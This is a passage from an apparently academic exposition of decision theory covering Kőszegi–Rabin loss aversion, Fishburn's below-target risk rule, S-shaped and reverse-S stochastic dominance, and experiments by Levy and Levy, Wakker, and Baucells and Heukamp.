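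People's choices therefore depend on when they form their expectations. Suppose someone faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If they expected to pay nothing and the offer comes as a surprise, the premium feels like a loss, and they may prefer to gamble. If they had planned to buy insurance, paying $55 involves no loss. Going without insurance would then mean an even chance of doing $45 worse or $55 better than expected, which someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would dislike.

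In both cases the expectation is already fixed when the person chooses. More money is then better whatever they expected, so they never choose a dominated option. They can choose one if they commit long before they learn the outcome, as with most insurance, because they will have come to expect whatever they chose by the time the outcome arrives. Kőszegi and Rabin call a choice that is best under these conditions a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium.

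### Why a free gamble can have a negative value

Suppose someone can commit to a free gamble that pays g with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its average payoff is pg. To this we add the feelings of gain and loss, treating the actual outcome and the outcome it is compared with as two independent draws from the gamble:

- With probability p(1 − p), the person wins and compares this with winning nothing. This adds ηg.
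- With probability (1 − p)p, they win nothing and compare this with winning. This subtracts ηλg.
- Otherwise the two amounts are the same, and there is no gain or loss.

The value of the gamble is therefore

pg + p(1 − p)ηg − p(1 − p)ηλg = pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)].

With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, a person would refuse a free 10% chance of $100. The average payoff contributes 10 to the gamble's value, feelings of gain add 9, and feelings of loss subtract 20.25, for a total of −1.25, while refusing is worth 0. The gamble could never leave them with less money, but they refuse it because having a chance of the prize would make winning nothing feel like a loss.

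This person refuses any free chance of the prize below 20% and accepts any chance above it. For other values of η and λ, the expression in square brackets is smallest when p is close to zero, where it approaches 1 − η(λ − 1). The person therefore accepts every free gamble of this kind if

η(λ − 1) ≤ 1.

The same condition prevents dominated choices among all prospects. For any two possible outcomes, getting the higher one and comparing it with the lower is as likely as the reverse, so each gain comes with an equally likely loss of the same size. As Kőszegi and Rabin show, the value of a prospect is then its mean minus ½η(λ − 1) times the average distance between two independent draws from it.

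We can calculate both parts one dollar at a time. Let q be the chance of getting past a particular dollar. That dollar adds q to the mean. It also adds 2q(1 − q) to the average distance, which is the chance that one draw gets past it and the other doesn't. Its total contribution to the value is

w(q) = q − η(λ − 1)q(1 − q).

If η(λ − 1) is at most 1 and losses count at least as much as gains, w never falls as q rises from 0 to 1. A dominant prospect's q is at least as large at every dollar, so its value is at least as high. In the example with λ = 2.25, w falls until q reaches 10%, so a small chance of a prize can be worse than no chance.

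### The link with rank-dependent utility

The function w has the same role as the weighting function in Quiggin's rank-dependent theory. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, examined this connection with η set to 1. They allowed any increasing utility function for money and proved that Kőszegi and Rabin's committed choosers respect first-order dominance exactly when λ is between 0 and 2. The weighting function is then

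w(q) = (2 − λ)q + (λ − 1)q².

A person with λ between 1 and 2 makes the same choices as someone who has no reference point but gives too little weight to the chance of doing well. An observer therefore cannot tell from these choices whether a person dreads disappointment or is pessimistic.

Masatlioglu and Raymond also proved that these preferences are exactly the ones that fit both rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility. In quadratic utility, a person assigns a score to every pair of possible outcomes and averages the scores by probability. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory has this form because it compares each outcome with every outcome the person might have expected. Conversely, any rank-dependent preference with this form must come from Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, with λ between 0 and 2.

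Experiments on probability weighting therefore also test the theory, and it does poorly. With λ = 1.5, the theory gives a 1% chance of the best prize a weight of 0.005. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate was 0.055, eleven times as large. The theory can explain why people overvalue unlikely prizes only if we add probability weights, which Kőszegi and Rabin left out for simplicity.

### How much loss aversion is too much

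The limit of 2 is not directly comparable with the estimates of λ from experiments. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, losing a dollar when one expected no change lowers utility by 1 + ηλ, because the person loses the dollar itself and also feels a loss. Gaining a dollar raises utility by 1 + η. Choices over small bets therefore measure the ratio (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) rather than λ itself. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, this ratio is only 1.625, so the person who refuses the free chance of $100 would look less loss-averse in an ordinary experiment than Tversky and Kahneman's median student.

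With η = 1, the limit of λ = 2 corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. Of the pooled estimates, Walasek and colleagues' average of 1.31 is within this limit, and Brown and colleagues' 1.955 is well above it. A smaller η allows a higher ratio, but Kőszegi and Rabin note that dominated choices follow whenever the ratio is 2 or more. If the ratio were 2.25, as in 1992, then η = 1 would imply λ = 3.5. A person with that λ would rather commit to getting nothing than to an even chance of $10 or $1,000. Hardly anyone would do this, so some part of the theory has to change.

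The most likely cause is the assumption that feelings of gain and loss grow in proportion to the amount. If they grow more slowly, a large prize can be worth the risk of disappointment. If we keep η = 1 and λ = 2.25 but raise each gain or loss in dollars to the power 0.88, as in the 1992 formula, the free 10% chance of $100 is worth about 3.5, and the person accepts it. They refuse a 10% chance only if the prize is below about $2.67.

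This doesn't remove all dominated choices. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that whether they occur depends on how steeply the feelings rise near zero. A power function with an exponent below 1 is infinitely steep there, so any λ above 1 leads the person to refuse some tiny free gamble. Keeping the feelings proportional and λ below 2 avoids such refusals but implies implausible choices at large stakes. Masatlioglu and Raymond find that, under plausible conditions, people who consistently reject an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also reject a gamble with a 99.46% chance of winning almost $100,000 and a 0.54% chance of losing $20,000.

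### Whether the refusals are a defect or a prediction

Kőszegi and Rabin defend the refusals as an extreme form of a real effect. They mention Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein's suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off by making staying in prison harder to bear. They also cite experiments by Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu (2006), in which people valued some risky prospects below their worst possible outcome.

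Their other evidence is that people pay a great deal to avoid modest losses. Justin Sydnor found that homeowners typically paid about $100 a year to lower their insurance deductible from $1,000 to $500. Only about 5% made a claim in any year, so the lower deductible was worth about $25 a year on average. Choosing it is very cautious, but it isn't a dominated choice, because a homeowner who makes a claim ends up better off with the lower deductible. Sydnor's finding therefore doesn't show that anyone would refuse a free chance of a gain.

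We also can't always treat such a refusal as extreme risk aversion. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that when η = 1 and λ exceeds 2, a person dislikes every increase in risk only if their utility for money is linear. If it is curved, they will sometimes prefer the riskier of two prospects with the same mean.

The experiments by Gneezy and colleagues provide the most direct support, but people can also give low valuations because they are confused, as critics argued about Oprea's experiment with boxes of money. A convincing test would ask people to commit to a free gamble, wait long enough for their expectations to adjust, and then learn the result. The delay is necessary because, in the theory, people judge risks that are resolved immediately by their average value.

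Even then, people might accept the gamble because they fail to foresee the disappointment. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that people underestimate how quickly their reference point will adjust to a choice. For now, the refusals are best seen as a genuine prediction about small stakes and early commitments, though little evidence supports it. At larger stakes, they mainly result from the simplified formula.

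The students' choice of A and D does not support the theory. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that B and C are the same combined prospect as A and D with a sure $10 added. Adding $10 to every outcome adds $10 to every expectation, so the feelings of gain and loss stay the same and the value rises by exactly 10. Under the theory, someone who considers both decisions together will therefore prefer B and C, whatever η and λ are.

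The two kinds of dominated choice also call for different advice. People who see the combinations added up abandon A and D, and Rabin and Weizsäcker regard the original choice as an error. A person who fears disappointment may understand the odds of a free gamble and still decline it. First-order dominance compares only amounts of money, but this person also cares about how missing out will feel.

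Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the reference point before they compare prospects. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) do this with Kőszegi and Rabin's utility function in *Fraction-degree reference dependent stochastic dominance*. They compare the areas between two distribution functions, as in second-order dominance, but multiply the areas below the reference point by (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). For any two reference points, the rule ranks some prospects one way under the first but not under the second.

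## Fishburn's rule: mean return and shortfall below a target

In 1977, two years before prospect theory appeared, Peter Fishburn built a dominance rule for investments around a fixed reference point, a target return such as zero or the interest on a safe deposit. Variance treats a return far above the average as just as risky as one equally far below it. According to *Testing Downside Risk Efficiency Under Market Distress* (Gonzalo and Olmo, 2008), A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 to minimise the probability of a disastrous result, and Markowitz proposed in 1959 to count only deviations below a target. Fishburn's measure of risk can accommodate both ideas.

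### Below-target risk

If t is the target and F is a prospect's distribution function, the prospect's below-target risk is

R = ∫ (t − x)^α dF(x), over outcomes x below t.

This is the average of the shortfalls, each raised to the power α, with outcomes that reach the target counted as zero. α can be zero or any positive number. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, list the familiar cases. With α = 0, every miss counts the same, so R is the probability of missing the target. With α = 1, R is the average shortfall, and with α = 2, it is the average squared shortfall.

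Prospect A dominates prospect B under Fishburn's rule if A's mean is no lower, its below-target risk is no higher, and the prospects differ in at least one of the two.

The exponent can decide which prospect wins. A sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing have the same mean, so only the risk matters. With a target of zero, the risks are:

| α | Sure loss of $10 | Even chance of losing $20 or nothing |
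|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½ | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |

The gamble dominates when α is below 1, and the sure loss dominates when α is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie.

### Who agrees with the rule

The rule corresponds to the utility function

u(x) = x at or above the target, and u(x) = x − k(t − x)^α below it,

where k ≥ 0 is the weight a person puts on falling short. Expected utility is then the mean minus k times R. If A has at least as high a mean and no more risk, A is at least as good for every k. Conversely, a person with k = 0 looks only at the mean, and a person with a large enough k prefers whichever prospect has less risk. So everyone with the same t and α agrees on A, whatever their k, only if A does at least as well on both counts.

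When t = 0 and α = 1, the function below zero becomes x + kx, or (1 + k)x, so a dollar gained adds 1 to value and a dollar lost reduces value by 1 + k. This is loss aversion with λ = 1 + k and a value function that is linear on each side of the reference point. Fishburn's rule is therefore equivalent to agreement among all people with such a value function and a λ of at least 1. *Risk Measures and Portfolio Choices for Gain-Loss Dependent Objectives* (Chow, 2025) derives the same condition from loss aversion. A must have no larger an expected loss than B, and any reduction in expected gain must come with at least as large a reduction in expected loss. Chow remarks that the early work on mean and shortfall never mentioned loss aversion, although its utility functions imply it.

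Suppose A is an even chance of losing $10 or winning $20, and B is an even chance of losing $20 or winning $30. Both have a mean of $5, but the average shortfall below zero is $5 for A and $10 for B, so A dominates. In terms of λ, A is worth 10 − 5λ and B is worth 15 − 10λ. The difference is 5(λ − 1), which is never negative when λ is at least 1.

The rule cannot rank A against a sure zero, because A has both a higher mean and more risk. A is worth more than nothing only if λ is below 2, which is the expected gain of $10 divided by the expected loss of $5. Investors call this the Omega ratio. Someone with Brown and colleagues' pooled average λ of 1.955 would narrowly accept A, while someone with the 1992 median of 2.25 would refuse it.

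Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978) note in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* that people with these straight-line functions dislike risk only when a prospect mixes gains with losses. The median person's function in their paper was about 4.8 times as steep below the target as above it. Many loss-averse people do not have straight-line functions. For example, someone whose v(x) is x² for gains and −1.25x² for losses is loss-averse but values A at 137.5 and B at 200, and so prefers B, contrary to the ranking above.

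Other values of α also describe loss-averse people. Below the target, the slope of u is 1 + kα(t − x)^(α−1), which is never less than 1, the slope above the target. When the target is zero and α is positive, u therefore satisfies even Neilson's strong form of loss aversion, which only a minority of Abdellaoui and colleagues' participants met.

### Agreement with the standard rules

With α = 1, Fishburn's rule is close to second-order dominance, which requires the average shortfall to be no larger at every possible target. Fishburn's rule compares only the mean and the average shortfall below one target, so it can rank many more pairs.

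Fishburn also proved when the standard rules carry over. Gonzalo and Olmo give the results, which hold for every target:

- If A first-order dominates B, A dominates under Fishburn's rule for every α.
- If A second-order dominates B, the same is true for α of 1 or more.
- If A third-order dominates B, the same is true for α of 2 or more.

Third-order dominance requires A's mean to be no lower and its average squared shortfall to be no larger at every target. It applies to risk averters whose utility function flattens more and more slowly as outcomes improve.

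The results follow from the shape of u. It never falls as outcomes improve, it is concave once α reaches 1, and it meets the third-order condition on curvature once α reaches 2. In each case, a person with this u belongs to the class of people who all accept the corresponding dominance ranking. The second and third results have an exception when two options have the same mean and the same risk. For example, an even chance of $10 or $20 second-order dominates an even chance of $5 or $25, but with a target of zero both have a mean of $15 and no risk, so Fishburn's rule does not rank one above the other.

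The limits on α matter. In the table above, every risk averter prefers the sure loss of $10 to the gamble, but with α = ½ the gamble dominates. For the third-order result, consider two prospects with a mean of $15:

| Prospect | Average shortfall below $10 | Average shortfall below $20 | Average squared shortfall below $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 75% chance of $10, 25% chance of $30 | 0 | 7.5 | 75 |
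| Y: 25% chance of $0, 75% chance of $20 | 2.5 | 5 | 100 |

X third-order dominates Y. With α = 2, Fishburn's rule agrees at a target of $20, but with α = 1 it favours Y.

A rule based on mean and variance lacks even the first of these guarantees. An even chance of $10 or $30 is better than a sure $10, but it has a higher variance as well as a higher mean, so the mean-variance rule does not rank the two. Fishburn's rule ranks the gamble higher at every target.

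### Measuring the exponent

Laughhunn and colleagues estimated α for 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe, using a method based on Fishburn's suggestions. A computer program first offered each manager a choice like losing $10 for certain or taking an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Choosing the gamble implies an α below 1.

The program then raised the probability p of the $20 loss and adjusted the other outcome to keep the means equal. At p = 0.95, the gamble had a 5% chance of a $180 gain. A manager is indifferent when the two risks are equal, so 10^α = p · 20^α, or p = 2^(−α). If a manager is indifferent at p = 0.75, α is about 0.42.

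Most of the managers (71%) were risk-seeking about returns below the target. Some groups imagined investing their own money, and others imagined deciding for their company. Even in the group with the largest stakes, where a single loss could reach $4 million, 55% had an average α below 1.

Most of these managers therefore fall outside the range in which Fishburn's rule is consistent with second-order dominance. Squared shortfall, the common choice in finance, implies the opposite of their attitude to pure losses.

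When Laughhunn and colleagues told 75 managers that losing $20 million could mean bankruptcy, 64% switched from taking risks to avoiding them. No single exponent can describe a person who gambles over ordinary losses but not over ruinous ones. The choices were hypothetical, and the managers might have been more careful with ordinary losses too if the losses had been real.

### Choosing a target

Fishburn's rule doesn't require the analyst to estimate k, but someone still has to choose the target t, and that choice can reverse a ranking. With α = 1, X dominates Y at a target of $10, but Y dominates X at a target of $20.

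Laughhunn and colleagues used zero as the target, reasoning that a manager could always get it by rejecting every risky option. In *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion* (2000), Berkelaar and Kouwenberg mention the interest on a safe asset, the expected return of the portfolio, and the liabilities of a pension fund or similar institution as other possible targets.

If each prospect's own mean is used as its target, the target differs between prospects, and the rule loses the guarantee about first-order dominance that it had with a fixed target. The sure $10 has no shortfall below its mean, while the even chance of $10 or $30 falls short of its mean of $20 by $5 on average. The gamble has both the higher mean and the larger shortfall, so the rule can no longer rank the two, even though the gamble never pays less than $10.

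### Gambling above the target

Above the target, u is a straight line, so risk there does not affect the ranking. With a target of zero, the rule ranks an even chance of $0 or $100 above a sure $49, although most people would take the sure amount.

Cumova and Nawrocki (2014), in *Portfolio optimization in an upside potential and downside risk framework*, consider this the main disadvantage of below-target risk in portfolio analysis. One remedy, which they trace to Duncan Holthausen's 1981 work, is to apply a power function to returns above the target as well. An exponent below 1 represents risk aversion about gains, but the analyst must also choose this exponent.

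The straight line also puts no limit on the size of a bet. With t = 0, α = 1 and λ = 1.5, the even chance of losing $10 or winning $20 is worth 2.5. The same bet at 100 times the stakes is worth 250, so an investor who likes the bet wants as much of it as possible. Giller (2025), in *Risk Limited Asset Allocation with a Budget Threshold Utility Function*, finds similar behaviour with a function that is straight below a threshold and flat above it. When the threshold is the expected profit, the trader should take either the largest position that outside limits allow or none at all.

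Berkelaar and Kouwenberg dealt with the problem by assuming that investors have no use for wealth above some cap. They worked out the best strategy for an investor who can trade continuously. If α is at most 1, the investor ends up with the cap when markets do well, exactly the target when they do moderately well, and nothing when they do badly. An investor with α above 1 accepts small shortfalls and is more prudent.

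In both cases, the share of wealth in stocks is V-shaped, high when the investor is poor or rich and lower in between. Investors also hold more stocks as their horizon gets shorter and when extreme returns become more likely. These strategies minimise below-target risk for the return they aim at, but Berkelaar and Kouwenberg doubt that users of such measures are aware of the gambling involved.

### Results for portfolios

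When returns are symmetric around their mean, the average squared shortfall below the mean is half the variance, so minimising one also minimises the other. Replacing variance with average squared shortfall below a target can therefore make a difference only if returns are asymmetric or the target is not the mean.

Jarrow and Zhao (2006), in *Downside Loss Aversion and Portfolio Management*, compared the best mean-variance portfolios with the best portfolios based on below-target risk. They found little difference when returns were close to a normal distribution, but significant differences when large losses were more likely than a normal distribution implies. In their view, this fits the industry's habit of using mean-variance methods for shares but not for bonds. Gonzalo and Olmo found that with American shares, too, portfolios based on below-target risk dominated mean-variance portfolios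 in periods of market distress.

Over longer periods, the advantage is harder to find. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta, 2026) tested 17 strategies on 18.6 years of returns for the companies now in the Dow Jones index and 14.1 years for those now in the Nasdaq-100. Replacing volatility (the square root of variance) with its downside counterpart made no significant difference to the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's excess return by its volatility. Using the market index's return as the target changed the ratio more in most cases, but the estimates were often imprecise. The Sharpe ratio counts unusually good returns as risk, so it is not an ideal test of a method that ignores them.

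The exponent also matters in practice. *Downside loss aversion: Winner or loser?* compares investors who penalise losses in proportion to their size with investors who penalise squared losses. When trading 13 European and 13 American assets monthly, those who penalised squared losses took significantly less risk but earned lower returns.

Chow compared dominance rules by finding the portfolio with the highest average return among those that dominate a benchmark. Under second-order dominance, this portfolio had an average return of 11.01%, a variance of 87.8 and an expected loss of 0.48%. Under the rule for straight-line loss aversion, the figures were 11.21%, 116.4 and 0.55%. The loss-aversion rule requires fewer people to agree, so more portfolios qualify. Here, the wider choice raised the average return by a fifth of a percentage point and the variance by about a third.

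## Dominance for S-shaped value functions

With α = 1, Fishburn's rule leaves out diminishing sensitivity, so it doesn't cover everyone with an S-shaped value function. Second-order dominance doesn't either, because it assumes risk aversion and these people take risks to avoid losses.

### Two bets that only lose

Suppose a narrow bet loses $40 or $60 at even odds, and a wide bet loses nothing or $100 at even odds. Both lose $50 on average. The area under the narrow bet's distribution function, measured from −$100, is 0 up to −$60, 10 up to −$40 and 50 up to zero. For the wide bet, the areas are 20, 30 and 50. The narrow bet's area is never larger, so it second-order dominates the wide bet, and no risk averter prefers the wide bet.

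People whose v is convex for losses instead prefer the wide bet. Switching from the narrow bet to the wide one replaces a $40 loss with no loss, and a $60 loss with a $100 loss. Both changes are $40, but the improvement is nearer the reference point, where v is steeper. Without probability weighting, the 1992 formula gives the narrow bet a value of −70.2 and the wide bet −64.7.

### The rule for S-shaped functions

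*Stochastic Dominance and Prospect Dominance with Subjective Weighting Functions* (Levy and Wiener, 1998) introduced the replacement, prospect stochastic dominance. Prospect A dominates prospect B if, for every loss y and every gain x, the area under A's distribution function between y and x is no larger than the area under B's.

To see where it comes from, let F and G be the distribution functions of A and B, and let D(y, x) be the area under G minus the area under F between y and x. As with utility, the difference in expected value is the gap G − F, weighted by the slope of v and added up over all outcomes. If we split this sum at zero and integrate each part by parts, with all outcomes between a and b, we get

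- for losses: v′(a) D(a, 0) + ∫ v″(x) D(x, 0) dx
- for gains: v′(b) D(0, b) − ∫ v″(x) D(0, x) dx

For an S-shaped v, v″ ≥ 0 for losses and v″ ≤ 0 for gains. So if D(y, 0) ≥ 0 for every loss y and D(0, x) ≥ 0 for every gain x, both parts are nonnegative and A is at least as good. These two conditions are equivalent to Levy and Wiener's, because the area from a loss y to a gain x is D(y, 0) + D(0, x), and either end can be moved as close to zero as we like.

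The rule can't be any less strict. Suppose a person values each dollar lost equally down to some loss y, and doesn't care about any loss beyond y or about gains. This v is S-shaped in the weak sense, and the person's expected value is higher for A than for B by D(y, 0), so they prefer B if D(y, 0) is negative. The same argument works for D(0, x) with a person who cares only about gains up to x.

Second-order dominance adds up the area under the cumulative distribution starting from the worst outcome, while the S-shaped rule starts at the reference point and works outwards in both directions. Between −$40 and zero, the area is 20 for the wide bet and 40 for the narrow one. Between −$60 and zero, it is 30 and 50, and between −$100 and zero, the areas are equal. The wide bet dominates because its area is never larger. But if people's reference point is $100 lower, the narrow bet becomes a gain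 of $60 or $40, the wide bet becomes a gain of $100 or nothing, and the narrow bet dominates.

A prospect that dominates another under the S-shaped rule also does at least as well under Fishburn's rule with a target of zero and α = 1. This is because the whole area under a prospect's cumulative distribution below zero is its average loss, so the dominant prospect must have no larger an average loss than the other, and no smaller an average gain. The reverse does not hold. Fishburn's rule ranks an even chance of losing $10 or winning $20 above an even chance of losing $20 or winning $30, but the S-shaped rule leaves this pair unranked because the second bet has the larger average gain. As Levy and Wiener point out, the S-shaped rule is still valid for people who are also loss-averse. However, it ranks fewer pairs than a rule that also assumed loss aversion could.

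### The opposite curve

Markowitz had suggested in 1952 that, for moderate amounts, utility might instead be concave for losses and convex for gains. Moshe Levy and Haim Levy derived a rule for everyone whose utility function has this reverse S shape and called it Markowitz stochastic dominance. A dominates B if the area under A's distribution function is no larger than the area under B's, both from the lowest outcome up to any loss and from any gain up to the highest outcome.

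When two prospects have the same mean and one dominates under the S-shaped rule, the other dominates under the reverse-S rule. Under these conditions, the two prospects must also have equal average losses and equal average gains. The reverse-S rule counts areas from the far ends instead of from zero, which then reverses every comparison. A single choice between two such prospects can therefore test one shape against the other.

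Levy and Levy (2002), in *Prospect Theory: Much Ado About Nothing?*, ran this contest. They objected that most evidence for the S shape came from prospects with only gains or only losses, whereas most real investments can bring either. One of their choices was between

- an even gamble: 50% chance of losing $3,000, 50% chance of gaining $4,500
- a lopsided gamble: 25% chance of losing $6,000, 75% chance of gaining $3,000

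Both gambles gain $750 on average. Between −$3,000 and zero, the area is 750 for the lopsided gamble and 1,500 for the even one, and from −$6,000 to zero it is 1,500 for both. Between zero and $3,000, the area is also 750 for the lopsided gamble and 1,500 for the even one, and from zero to $4,500 it is 2,250 for both. So the lopsided gamble dominates for S-shaped functions and the even gamble for reverse-S functions. The even gamble was chosen by 71% of people and the lopsided one by 27%. In two similar choices, 62% and 76% chose the option that the reverse-S rule favours, and Levy and Levy concluded that at least 62–76% of people did not have an S-shaped value function.

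### What probability weighting does to the result

The conclusion assumes that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In 2003, Wakker's *The Data of Levy and Levy (2002)* evaluated the same gambles using the full 1992 version of prospect theory, including its decision weights.

| | Even gamble | Lopsided gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the loss | 0.454 (instead of 0.50) | 0.294 (instead of 0.25) |
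| Weight of the gain | 0.421 (instead of 0.50) | 0.568 (instead of 0.75) |
| Score with stated probabilities | −471 | −327 |
| Score with decision weights | −483 | −743 |

If probabilities are taken at face value, the S-shaped v prefers the lopsided gamble, as the rule requires. Probability weighting hardly changes the score of the even gamble, because both the loss and the gain count for less. For the lopsided gamble, the larger weight on the $6,000 loss lowers the score by about 207 points, and the smaller weight on the gain lowers it by another 209. Prospect theory with an S-shaped v therefore predicts the even gamble, which the majority chose. Wakker found that it also predicts the other two majority choices.

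In the 1992 theory an outcome's weight depends on its rank, so equally likely outcomes can have different weights. Levy and Levy had thought weighting unimportant because no probability in their experiments was below 25%. But in one contest, where each gamble had four equally likely outcomes, the best and worst each have a weight of 0.29, and the two in between have weights of only 0.13 and 0.16. In all three contests, most people chose the gamble with both the higher maximum and the higher minimum.

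In an earlier paper, Haim Levy and Wiener proved that weighting preserves a ranking under the S-shaped rule if the weighting functions for gains and losses are both convex. The 1992 functions are concave for small probabilities, so that guarantee doesn't apply to them.

In their reply, *Risk-Aversion, Risk-Seeking, and Subjective Probability Weighting*, Levy and Levy (2003) called Wakker's note "technically correct" but gave two reasons for keeping their conclusion. One was that in several earlier theories, including the 1979 version of prospect theory, probability weighting does not distort choices between prospects whose outcomes are all equally likely. This might support their conclusion for the comparison with four equal chances, but not for the gamble with chances of 25% and 75%.

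The other reason was a further experiment, in which one prospect dominated the other under the S-shaped rule, both with the stated probabilities and with the 1992 weights. Half the participants chose the dominated prospect. This counts against the claim that nearly everyone has an S-shaped value function, but random choice would produce the same split, so it is little evidence for the reverse S.

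Levy and Levy also argued that Kahneman and Tversky had themselves ignored weighting when they argued for the S shape in 1979, and that with the 1992 weights their findings would fit a linear or even a reverse-S function. This may be true of choices between a gamble and a sure amount, but it fails for the 1979 problems that compared a 25% chance of 6,000 with separate 25% chances of 4,000 and 2,000. With the 1992 weights and a linear v, the single prize is worth 1,744 and the two smaller prizes 1,423. The single prize is also worth more under a convex v, yet most people chose the smaller ones. For losses, the two smaller amounts are the better option under a linear or concave v, yet most people chose the single large one. Explaining both majority choices requires an S shape that is more strongly curved than the 1992 exponent of 0.88 provides.

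In *Reevaluation of the results of Levy and Levy (2002a)*, Baucells and Heukamp (2004) reanalysed the Levys' further experiment, reported in a companion article, and also found the data consistent with cumulative prospect theory. Wakker was clearly right that the 2002 data don't refute the S shape. But the data fit both an S-shaped v with weighting and a reverse-S v without it, so they can't show which is right. Distinguishing the two required choices in which weighting matters less.

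### Taking weighting out of the comparison

Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp developed rules for this purpose in *Stochastic Dominance and Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2006). In cumulative prospect theory, the slopes of v and the weighting function both affect how much a gap between the two distribution functions matters. An S-shaped v is steepest near the reference point, so it gives gaps there the most weight. A convex weighting function adds to this emphasis because it is steeper at higher probabilities, and the probabilities being weighted grow towards the reference point from either side. The usual inverse-S function is also steep near a probability of zero, so it magnifies gaps among the most extreme gains and losses, while the flatness of v there reduces their effect.

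If nothing at all is known about the weighting functions, Baucells and Heukamp show, the S-shaped rule can rank only the pairs that first-order dominance ranks. They therefore assume that the functions are convex above some probability c and leave them free below it. A dominates B for everyone with such weighting functions and an S-shaped v if

- A dominates B by Levy and Wiener's rule, and
- A's distribution function is nowhere above B's in the tails.

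A loss is in the tails if, for either prospect, the probability of an outcome that bad or worse is below c. A gain is in the tails if, for either prospect, the probability of a better outcome is below c. With c = 0 there are no tails, so the rule reduces to the original one, and with c = 1 it reduces to first-order dominance. A common inverse-S function turns convex only at a probability of about 0.37, but it is nearly straight over a range below that, and Baucells and Heukamp consider a c of 0.1 high enough for most purposes.

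This rule cannot rank the even and lopsided gambles for any c above zero, because only the lopsided gamble can lose $6,000. To get a ranking, the experimenter can give both prospects the same best and worst outcomes, each with a probability of at least c, so that the steep part of the weighting function affects both equally.

Baucells and Heukamp put 12 choices of this general kind to 277 undergraduates, MBA students and professionals, mostly executives. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in one of two stocks and saw the possible gains and losses a month later. Nobody was paid. Five of the choices concerned the shapes of the value and weighting functions:

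| Favoured by the S-shaped rule | Alternative | Chose the favoured option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% $0, 40% $1,000, 40% $2,000, 10% $3,000 | 50% $0, 50% $3,000 | 74% |
| 50% −$3,000, 50% $0 | 10% −$3,000, 40% −$2,000, 40% −$1,000, 10% $0 | 65% |
| ⅓ −$6,000, ½ $3,000, ⅙ $4,500 | ⅙ −$6,000, ⅓ −$3,000, ½ $4,500 | 76% |
| 26% −$6,000, 72% $3,000, 2% $4,500 | 2% −$6,000, 48% −$3,000, 50% $4,500 | 81% |
| 25% −$6,000, 75% $3,000 | 50% −$3,000, 50% $4,500 | 37% |

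The last row repeats the lopsided and even gambles, and most people again chose the even one. The majorities in all the other rows went the other way. In each of the first three rows, the means are equal and the alternative dominates under a weighted version of the reverse-S rule, so these majorities count against the reverse S. The weighted version requires weighting functions that are concave up to a probability of 0.9 in the first two rows, which is more than Baucells and Heukamp would normally assume, but only two thirds in the third.

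The fourth row differs from the fifth by a few percentage points of probability, enough to give both options the same range of outcomes. Support for the option favoured by S-shaped value functions was 37% in the fifth row and 81% in the fourth. The 1992 formula does not predict so large a change. It still scores that option lower in the fourth row, at −744 against −618, and so predicts the wrong majority. Baucells and Heukamp suggest that people use the range of outcomes as a criterion, which would fit both rows. If so, the formula that Wakker used predicted the original choice correctly partly because it gave the same answer as this simpler criterion.

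### Loss aversion and the chance of winning

Baucells and Heukamp also added loss aversion, by the slope definition. In their full rule, an advantage for A in one place can make up for a disadvantage in another, provided v is at least as steep where A has the advantage. For an S-shaped and loss-averse v, this allows three kinds of offset:

- an advantage among smaller losses offsets a disadvantage among larger losses;
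- an advantage among smaller gains offsets a disadvantage among larger gains;
- an advantage at a loss of some size offsets a disadvantage at gains of that size or more.

The last kind is new. It lets the rule prefer a bet with less to lose even when it also has less to gain, which Levy and Wiener's rule never does. Because it compares losses with gains, it also needs an assumption about the two weighting functions. Each must be straight over a middle range of probabilities, and the one for losses must be at least as steep there. The tails again have to satisfy first-order dominance. (Dropping the S shape and keeping only loss aversion gives another rule, which allows only the last kind of offset.)

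The seven remaining choices tested these predictions. In each, loss-averse people should choose the favoured option, though in four the prediction also depended on the value function being S-shaped.

| Largest gain | Needs the S shape | Chance of a gain: favoured | Chance of a gain: alternative | Chose the favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | No | 10% | 50% | 43% |
| $3,000 | No | 20% | 50% | 61% |
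| $3,000 | No | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| $2,000 | Yes | 50% | 70% | 46% |
| $1,000 | Yes | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| $5,000 | Yes | 35% | 35% | 74% |
| $4,500 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 77% |

The prediction failed twice, though in one case the 46% isn't reliably below half. In the clearer failure, one option gave a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a 10% chance of gaining $1,000 and otherwise nothing. The alternative was an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000, and 57% took it. Baucells and Heukamp think some people choose whichever option is more likely to bring a gain, a habit John Payne had documented in 2005. In both failures, the alternative was more likely to bring a gain.

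The habit can't be the whole explanation, because in the second and fifth rows the alternative also had the better chance of winning and most people still chose the favoured option. The second row is nearly the same choice as the first with the stakes tripled, so Baucells and Heukamp suggest that loss aversion grows with the stakes and that people rely on the chance of winning when little is at risk. Professionals, to whom $1,000 presumably matters less, violated loss aversion more often in the first row than students did (65% against 52%). This fits Zeif and Yechiam's finding that loss aversion disappears for small amounts, although the amounts here were large and hypothetical.

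Across these seven choices, 24% of people agreed with the theory every time and 76% agreed at least four times. The first result is more impressive, because someone choosing at random would have less than a 1% chance of agreeing every time but a 50% chance of agreeing at least four times.

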